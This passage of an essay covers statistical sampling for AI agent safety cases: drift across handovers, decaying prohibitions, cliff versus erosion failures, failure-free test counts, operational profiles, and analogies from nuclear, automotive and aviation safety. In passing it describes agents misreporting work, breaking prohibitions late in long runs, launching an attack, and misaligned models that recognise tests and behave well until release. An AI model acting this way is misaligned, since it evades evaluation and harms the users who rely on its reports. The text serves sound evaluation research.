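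The newer models did worse when they took over a run after GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it. So a model that never starts to drift may still continue another model's drift, which matters for agents that take over half-finished work.

In another version, the agent had to minimize emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, most of the models put each new quarter's money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held, so the portfolio as a whole was still wrong. The experiments used ten runs per condition and models that are now more than a year old, so the details may not apply to current agents.

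Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes, because an agent's flawed output becomes part of the input for its later decisions. *LLM agents security duality*, a 2026 survey, is one of several works that describe this mechanism. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested it by having models keep a running total, looking up a number and adding it at each turn. The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen fraction were wrong. The more errors there were in the history, the more new ones the models made at turn 100, and larger models had the same problem.

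The accuracy of Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering stayed stable even when every previous answer was wrong. Most current agents reason this way, so the spread of simple errors may be less of a concern than it was. But an agent that has skipped code review nine times might treat skipping it a tenth time as normal practice, whereas a wrong sum is an obvious thing to recompute.

Agents can also fail late in a run because they lose track of earlier instructions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents keep performing required actions but increasingly break prohibitions. The main proposed explanation is that a prohibition stated early on gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the run's text grows, until it is too weak to override the model's default behavior. Required actions last longer partly because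 the agent's own recent messages contain examples of them. If so, checking that an agent still signs its messages at step 400 wouldn't show that it still follows an instruction not to touch the production database. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same danger for agents that operate computers, which can lose earlier safeguards and then do something irreversible.

It is hard to tell from success rates whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a run. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant risk of failure for every minute the task would take a person. He withdrew this proposal in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a new analysis showed success on long tasks falling more slowly than a constant risk would predict.

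Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the data can't support that conclusion either. Suppose the chance of failure at every step is 1% for half of all tasks and 10% for the other half. The average risk falls from 5.5% at the first step to about 1.5% after 30 steps, even though the risk within each task is constant, because most of the runs on harder tasks have already failed by then.

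Zhao also tested whether the same steps get harder inside a longer task. Qwen3-8B worked through chains of 24 or 48 simple arithmetic steps, with the first 24 identical. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs and 573 of 800 long ones. Accuracy also dropped in three more experiments, one with a different model. Most of the drop seems to come from the longer list of numbers in the prompt rather than the extra steps.

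These results come from small models doing arithmetic, so they don't measure rates of misconduct. They do support OpenAI's point about length, because extrapolating from accuracy on 24-step tasks to 48-step tasks would have overestimated accuracy even on the first 24 steps.

### Runs that turn on an early choice

A defender of highlight sampling can reply that a long run may contain few decisions that matter. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) takes the view that in failed runs of dozens or hundreds of steps, a single early decision introduces the error that causes the failure. If misconduct works the same way, an evaluator can save a run just before that decision and replay it from there many times. Fifty ten-step replays use as many steps as one 500-step run. Järviniemi and colleagues did something similar when they resumed Mythos 5 from a summary written just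 before its attack.

The best evidence on how failures spread over a run comes from Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They took 47 runs in which a coding agent had failed to fix a real software bug and restarted the agent from many points in each one. The share of restarts that succeeded estimated the agent's chance of success from that point. If a single drop in that chance accounted for at least half of the total loss, they called the failure a cliff, and otherwise erosion. A run whose chances went from 60% to 55%, then to 10% and finally to zero would be a cliff, because the largest drop is 45 of the 60 points. A run that lost the same 60 points in four drops of 15 would be erosion.

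Seventeen of the 47 failures were cliffs, in which a single decision caused most of the damage, and 30 were erosion, in which the damage built up over the run. A weaker agent had 20 cliffs and 40 erosions. Cliffs made up about a third of each agent's failures, so they can't be dismissed, but that share is too small to justify testing only single decisions.

The largest drop tended to come early, at a median of 28% through the run, usually before the agent had edited anything. This supports the defender's claim about early choices. But these choices rarely looked pivotal. In one run, the agent searched for the wrong part of a program at step 6, and its success rate on restarting fell from nine in 32 to zero. About 81% of the decisive steps involved only reading, compared with 75% of all steps.

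Four OpenAI models read the transcripts to find these steps, but only seven of their 188 answers named the decisive one. Shen and colleagues tested 95 of the steps the models had blamed and found that the agent's chances of success hadn't fallen at 64 of them. The two newest models also reported a mistake in eight out of ten successful runs. An evaluator who picked pivotal moments by having a model read transcripts would mostly replay the wrong ones.

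Replaying from a known turning point therefore takes little compute, but Shen and colleagues needed about 331 restarts per failed run to look for one. Even then, their simulations suggest the method identifies the exact step only 28% of the time, partly because many failures have several small drops of similar size.

A replay also keeps the history fixed, so it may test a new model in a situation that model would never have reached. If the history contains another model's bad habits, the new model may copy them, as happened in the stock-trading runs.

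### What would tell the two pictures apart

Shen and colleagues measured failures to fix bugs, and misconduct may follow a different pattern. An evaluator could study misconduct with the same method by collecting complete runs that ended in it, restarting the agent from successive points in each run, and recording how often it misbehaves again. A sudden jump in that rate, such as from 2% to 80%, would show that the outcome depended on one choice. A slow rise would mean that the routine steps were part of the cause.

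The evaluator has to look at each run separately to tell gradual erosion from abrupt failure. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) points out that an average can change gradually even when every run changes abruptly, if the changes come at different times. If one of 100 runs went wrong at each step, the share of runs that had gone wrong would rise by one percentage point per step, which would look like gradual erosion.

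Changing the history would provide more direct evidence. The evaluator could take a run that ended in misconduct, replace its small lapses with correct steps and let the agent continue from just before the serious act. If the agent then behaves well, the lapses mattered. The evaluator could also leave the lapses in and change only the suspected turning point. If the run still goes wrong, the failure didn't depend on that choice. Neither test works well if the edited history looks artificial, since the agent may notice and behave differently.

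Sudden jumps in the probability of misconduct will be much easier to find than gradual increases. Eight restarts on each side of a step are usually enough to reveal a jump from 2% to 80%. Reliably detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 restarts at each of the two points, and a run that drifts into misconduct may contain dozens of rises that small. Researchers with limited budgets will therefore tend to find sudden jumps, even if most misconduct builds up gradually.

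## What kind of sampling a safety case needs

A developer who wants to release an agent has to combine evidence about routine work, pivotal moments and long runs into one argument that the agent is safe enough. Engineers in other industries have long written such arguments as safety cases. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Carmakers and healthcare providers now use them too, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks.

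A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "this coding agent won't cause serious harm at this company". The developer breaks it into narrower claims until there is evidence to support each one. Some claims are about how often something happens, and others are about what the agent could or would do in a bad situation. A single case may therefore need both representative and highlight sampling.

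### Matching tests to claims

A safety case might claim that the agent misreports its work in fewer than one session in 1,000. To support a claim about frequency, the tests have to follow the agent's *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the demands it meets in actual use. The software engineer John Musa set out this method in a 1993 article. A demand is one complete request, which for an agent might be a whole coding task. If we instead count each turn as a demand, the invented agent from the earlier arithmetic has a profile of 99.5% routine turns and 0.5% pivotal ones.

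*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) objects that an agent's profile is open-ended, because the agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing it. This is a serious problem for evaluators who build their tests from a list. Evaluators who draw real sessions at random, as OpenAI does in deployment simulation, don't need a list, because the sample automatically reflects the profile of past use. But a new agent may attract new kinds of requests.

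Another claim might be that the agent can't carry out a cyberattack. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calls this an inability argument. In a control argument, the system could cause harm but something stops it, and in a trustworthiness argument, it could cause harm but won't. A random sample of coding sessions is almost worthless for an inability argument, because few users ask for a cyberattack and even fewer try hard to get one. The evaluator has to choose the tasks and prompts most likely to reveal the ability, and one reproducible success refutes the claim.

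Claims about trustworthiness also need hard cases, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how much evidence a good one can provide. Suppose an unsafe model would fail a certain test 90% of the time and a safe model would fail it 10% of the time. A pass is then nine times as likely from the safe model. If the evaluator instead used easier prompts, which the unsafe model fails once in 1,000 attempts and the safe model half as often, it would take about 4,400 passes in a row to provide equally strong evidence. But even a dramatic test can't help the evaluator distinguish the two models if both would fail it 90% of the time.

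Kaur's rates are illustrative, and nobody knows how often an unsafe model would fail a given test. A developer could estimate this by running the test on a model trained to misbehave, though a model that became misaligned by accident might behave differently.

In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) show how much depends on this assumption. They imagine a coding assistant that is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned and passes 1,000 tests. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code in 1% of tasks, it would have about a one in 23,000 chance of passing them all, so the developer can be very confident that the assistant is aligned. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code in only one task in 10,000, it would pass all the tests 90% of the time. And if it would recognise every test and behave well until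 release, passing provides no evidence that the assistant is aligned.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) separate low-stakes from high-stakes settings. Their low-stakes example is an AI research agent that works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, after which the developers reset everything. They argue that a few bad actions there can't do unacceptable damage, so the developer only has to keep the error rate below some limit. Where a single action could be catastrophic, the developer also has to consider the worst case.

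Limiting the damage an agent can do may reduce the need to test it on hard cases. An agent that can delete a company's production database needs to be tested in situations that might lead it to do so. If the company lets it work only on a disposable copy, many of the same mistakes would do little harm, and a random sample can show whether they are rare enough.

### How many passes are enough?

Suppose an agent fails each demand with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that it passes N demands in a row is (1 − q)^N. To claim with 99% confidence that q is below one in 1,000, an evaluator needs so many passes that an agent with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 would have had only a 1% chance of achieving them:

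(1 − 0.001)^N = 0.01

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) put the answer at 4,602 in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. They add that the claim also depends on every result being judged correctly and on test cases occurring with the same probabilities as they do in actual use.

When q is small, the number of passes is approximately

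N = ln(1/α) / q

where 1 − α is the confidence level. The logarithm is about 3.0 for 95% confidence and 4.6 for 99%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Passes for 95% confidence | Passes for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million |

Ruling out a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations would take about 30 million conversations, roughly 23 times as many as OpenAI used in its whole study of deployment simulation. If the grader catches only 85% of failures, the number rises to about 35 million. If it also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, people will have to review about 35,000 false alarms.

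A single real failure also ends a failure-free test. In the nuclear industry, engineers then correct the software and restart the test from zero. A developer who retrains a model after a failure should also start over, because the earlier passes came from a different model.

Some industries have targets that no feasible amount of testing could confirm. In aerospace, the target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing, or more than 340,000 years. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that this figure is a goal for the safety argument, and that nobody has measured it. AI developers would find such a figure even harder to justify, because they lack base rates and a full list of ways their systems can fail.

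When a claim is too hard to support, a safety case can sometimes use a weaker one, as happened at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to Bishop and colleagues, the original requirement was that the reactor's emergency shutdown software fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because engineers could make a stronger claim for a simpler hardware backup. Regulators accepted the weaker claim based on other evidence, and tests with 5,000 simulated demands later supported it.

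An AI developer could similarly add a monitor or require human approval, and then make a weaker claim about the agent itself. But the backup must not fail for the same reasons as the agent. If the monitor uses the same model, it may accept the same bad excuse for skipping a review. Sizewell's software was also much easier to test than an agent is, because it reset after each shutdown and the right response to every simulated emergency was to shut the reactor down.

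### Failures that nobody has seen yet

Even a perfect judge has to know what counts as a failure, and an agent may fail in ways nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. The idea comes from ecology, where researchers want to know how likely the next animal is to belong to a species they haven't seen.

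The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind can be estimated by the share of observations so far whose kind has appeared exactly once. This is the Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If 60 kinds of failure had each appeared in exactly one of 1,000 sessions, with no more than one kind in any session, the chance of a new kind in the next session would be about 6%. The reasoning is that if many kinds of failure have appeared only once, there are probably many others that haven't appeared yet.

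Li, Hays and colleagues give an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. The developer can check this limit after every session and stop as soon as it is low enough. They tested the method on SWE-chat sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance was below 10%. Combining a cheap grader with spot checks reduced the number of sessions that needed a reliable label to 896, but raised the total number of sessions to 8,943.

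A 10% chance of a new failure in every session is worrying, although many of those failures would be minor. The method also doesn't account for how much harm a failure would do. Li, Hays and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage. For such events, a developer needs hard tests, restrictions on what the agent can do, or both.

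### When the tests don't match use

The 4,600 figure assumes that the tests follow the operational profile. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) work out what an evaluator can claim when the tests don't follow it. The earlier weighting formula isn't enough here because, if the agent passed every test, there are no failures to weight and the estimated failure rate is zero whatever the mix of tests.

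Suppose demands of class i make up a share pᵢ of use, the agent fails them with probability qᵢ, and it has passed all nᵢ tests in that class. Its overall failure rate is

Q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …

If failures are rare, the chance of passing every test is about e^−(n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + …). The evaluator sets aside any combination of failure rates that would have made this clean result less likely than α. For the combinations that remain,

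n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … ≤ ln(1/α)

We can think of ln(1/α) as a budget for hidden failures. Raising qᵢ uses up the budget at a rate of nᵢ and raises the overall failure rate at a rate of pᵢ. The worst case spends the whole budget on the class with the most use per test, so

Q ≤ ln(1/α) × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ

Bishop and Povyakalo reach this formula through a longer derivation. It is conservative, because the true chance of passing every test is never higher than the approximation. In one of their examples, where tests match use, the formula gives almost exactly the right limit, just under 0.1%. In another, where a class with only six tests makes up about a tenth of use, it gives 5.1%, while the exact limit is 4.0%.

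For the invented agent, suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 tests and the agent passes them all. The table shows the highest failure rates consistent with that result, each at 95% confidence:

| Tests passed | Limit on overall failure rate | Limit on failure rate in pivotal turns |
|---|---|---|
| 15 pivotal, 2,985 routine (follows use) | 0.1% | 18% |
| 1,500 pivotal, 1,500 routine | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2,900 pivotal, 100 routine | 3% | 0.1% |

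In the last row, routine turns have the most use per test, so the limit is 3.0 × 0.995/100, or about 3%. That is 30 times the limit that the same number of tests would give if they were allocated in proportion to use. The evaluator has shown that the agent behaves well in pivotal turns but has run only 100 tests on routine turns, which make up 99.5% of the agent's use.

The first row has the opposite weakness. Its overall limit is excellent, but the agent could still misbehave in up to 18% of pivotal turns. The even split seems much better than either extreme for most purposes. It doubles the overall limit but reduces the limit for pivotal turns to 0.2%.

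If a pivotal failure does more harm than a routine one, the evaluator can account for that too. Let cᵢ be the harm done by one failure in class i. By the same argument, the expected harm per demand is at most ln(1/α) times the largest value of cᵢpᵢ/nᵢ. This limit is lowest when the number of tests in each class is proportional to the class's share of use times the harm per failure. If a pivotal failure is 100 times as bad as a routine one, about a third of the tests should be pivotal. Unlike Neyman allocation, this rule doesn't require a guess about the failure rates.

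Qi and colleagues similarly propose choosing scenarios by how often they arise and how serious a failure would be. They offer this as a design principle without a fixed formula, but the rule above could supply one for tests with no failures.

Evaluators can also protect a claim against changes in use by running extra tests on rare classes, as Bishop and Povyakalo suggest. For the invented agent, adding 300 pivotal tests to the 3,000 sampled in proportion to use would keep the overall limit at 0.1% even if the share of pivotal turns rose from 0.5% to 10.5%. It would also reduce the limit for pivotal turns from 18% to about 1%. This is a large benefit for 10% more testing, especially if the agent may soon get more permissions.

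Like the earlier weighting, this formula can't correct the results of a suite with no routine tests. The extra pivotal tests also have to differ from one another, because 300 runs of one staged crisis would reveal little about other crises.

### Operational profiles for language models

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a method that applies operational profiles to language models. It defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without a failure, when those tasks follow the profile. This standard is demanding, since a model that succeeds at 87% of tasks has only about a 25% chance of completing ten in a row.

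HIP-LLM divides tasks into domains, such as coding, and then into subdomains, such as Python and C++. It estimates a success rate for each subdomain, using results from one to inform the estimates for others in the same domain. It then averages the rates, weighting each by its subdomain's share of use. Because people may disagree about what to assume before seeing data, the method tries a range of starting assumptions and reports the resulting range of estimates.

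Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested how much the profile matters, using two sets of reading questions, BoolQ and RACE-H. GPT-4o got about 91% right on BoolQ and 55% on RACE-H, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 90% and 84%. If RACE-H questions made up 10% of use, both models would answer nearly 90% of questions correctly. If they made up 90%, Sonnet's rate would fall only to about 85%, but GPT-4o's would fall to 59%. A developer therefore needs to know the profile much more precisely for a model whose accuracy varies widely between types of question.

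Their simulations provide less support for using an accurate profile. They invented a system with known reliability and tried several profiles, including the true one and one based on the sizes of the test sets. With the larger samples, all four statistical methods estimated the system's reliability more accurately with the test-set profile than with the true one. The errors were all around one percentage point or less, so this may have been chance. The experiment didn't show much benefit from using the true profile, though that is no reason to use a wrong one.

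Developers can estimate a profile from a log of past use. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for groups of agents that work together, using the imprecise Dirichlet model. If a class appears m times among M logged demands, the model gives it a share between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is a small number the evaluator chooses. With s = 2 and 1,000 logged demands, a class that appeared five times gets a share of 0.5% to 0.7%. A class that never appeared gets up to 0.2% instead of zero, so the evaluator still has a reason to test it.

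HIP-LLM's biggest limitation for agents is that it assumes tasks are independent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues state that this assumption fails when an agent's memory or use of tools connects one task to the next. They intend the method for models that start each task in a new session and retain nothing from earlier ones.

They did examine the effect of memory by asking a model 299 BoolQ questions in one continuous session. They then recalculated the results with success rates of 94% and 94.5% instead of 91.5%, to represent different amounts of dependence. They found it reassuring that the estimates shifted smoothly. But changing the average success rate isn't a good test of dependence, because the greater danger is that one failure makes others more likely.

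Treating a whole run as one demand solves part of the problem, because steps within a run can then depend on one another without invalidating the calculation, as long as the developer resets the agent between runs. To support a claim of fewer than one bad run in 1,000, the evaluator then needs about 4,600 complete runs, each as long as a real one, which takes far more testing than 4,600 single steps. Runs that share a codebase or a user may still fail together, and an agent that keeps notes between runs never fully resets.

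*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of statistical certificates for agents' multi-step tasks, notes that these certificates depend on assumptions that audits don't test, and that changing those assumptions can substantially change the result. A safety case should therefore state its assumptions about independence and use next to the failure rate.

### Road miles and routine flights

Developers of automated vehicles face the same choice between testing in ordinary use and testing in staged dangerous situations. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of American drivers, which was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would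 need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

Those miles would also have to be representative, because driving only on sunny motorways would show little about how the car handles city streets in the rain. Developers therefore also use test tracks and simulations, where they can test how the car responds to a pedestrian stepping out or another car cutting in as many times as they like. Ordinary driving shows how often those situations arise.

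Such scenarios are easier to choose for cars than for many AI agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) observes that developers can largely describe a car's operating conditions in advance, by weather, type of road and speed, but can't do this for a military command agent, whose surroundings are contested. The paper suggests that testers declare the limits within which the agent will work, sample situations systematically within them, and make claims only about what they have covered. This approach would suit a coding agent that works on one company's projects better than a personal assistant with access to the whole internet.

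Aviation has a closer equivalent to reading ordinary transcripts. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, trained observers sit in the cockpit during scheduled flights and record the problems the crew faces, the mistakes it makes and how it handles them. Researchers at the University of Texas developed the method with airlines in the 1990s.

These audits show how often crews make mistakes on ordinary flights, which accident investigations can't show. If a crew skipped a checklist before a crash, investigators can explain in detail how this contributed, but they can't tell from the crash how often other crews skip the same checklist and land safely. If an audit finds that crews skip it on one flight in 20, the airline has a widespread problem that it should fix before the next accident. The audit also shows how crews catch their mistakes, which investigators seldom see because they study flights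 where the mistakes weren't caught.

An audit is unlikely to include a crash, so airlines need investigations too. Pilots may also fly more carefully when someone is watching. Airlines try to reduce this effect by keeping observations confidential and promising not to punish anyone for what the observers see. An AI developer can read the records of ordinary sessions without having an observer present, although an agent may still reason about whether someone will check its work.

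### What AI safety cases say about representative tests

Recent work on AI safety cases supports both kinds of sampling but doesn't yet offer a standard for how representative the tests should be. Kaur comes closest, arguing that inferring real-world behavior from tests requires a large enough sample, inputs that represent real use, and evidence that good behavior extends beyond the prompts tested. Kaur compared eight test suites and found them large enough for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

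*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* argues that evaluators should deliberately search for extreme errors, because a system can make a few of them and still have an excellent average, and should treat any chance of catastrophe as unacceptable until they have analysed it exhaustively. This is a good argument against relying on averages alone. But a developer who finds an extreme failure still has to decide how urgent it is and whether a safeguard is enough, and that depends partly on how often the situation arises.

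Buhl and colleagues give representativeness a clearer role. Their argument for low-stakes settings requires human judgments to be reliable across the relevant distribution of questions, and training to continue after release to keep the error rate within its limit. The argument is a sketch, and they don't think it could support a strong safety case today. Still, because training continues, the argument doesn't assume that a sample from before release will stay representative as use changes.

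Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that safety cases for advanced AI rely too heavily on showing that a finished system doesn't misbehave in tests. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the argument for its safety. If they are right, better sampling will improve AI safety cases but can't make up for weak evidence about how developers trained the system or how they'll respond to problems after release.

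The strength of the argument also depends on how many uncertain claims it combines. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case about cyber misuse, with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. If one component were "our tests represent real use" and the developer was only 90% sure of it, the developer couldn't be more than 90% confident in the overall claim, however many tests the agent had passed. Independent evidence for the same claim, such as a random sample of past sessions and monitoring after a limited release, could help.

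### Who can draw a random sample?

An outside evaluator can stage a crisis with only access to the model, but estimating how often the model misbehaves in use also requires records of that use, which the developer usually holds. Public collections such as WildChat are a partial substitute, but they gave much worse forecasts for the kinds of misbehavior linked to agents.

Developers have begun to give outsiders more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report, also drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Documents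 and answers help an evaluator find weak points in an argument, but they can't replace a sample of sessions.

The latest arrangements go further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests models for scheming) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

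An evaluator inside the company may still be unable to draw a random sample, because the company may have good reasons to keep most employees out of users' conversations. If the company chooses which transcripts the evaluator sees, even a thousand may not be representative, because nobody outside the company knows how likely each session was to be included.

A credible estimate would require a complete list of eligible sessions, the number of sessions the company left out and the reasons, and a random selection that the evaluator controls. To limit how many private messages the evaluator reads, the company could run a grader they had both agreed on and report only the counts. The evaluator could check the grader on sessions from employees or from users who had agreed to share them. Those sessions may differ from the rest, so the grader's error rates would remain uncertain.

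The evaluator should also be free to publish the number of sessions examined and how they were chosen. Readers of a report that describes ten serious incidents but redacts the number of sessions can't tell whether the incidents came from 1,000 sessions or ten million.
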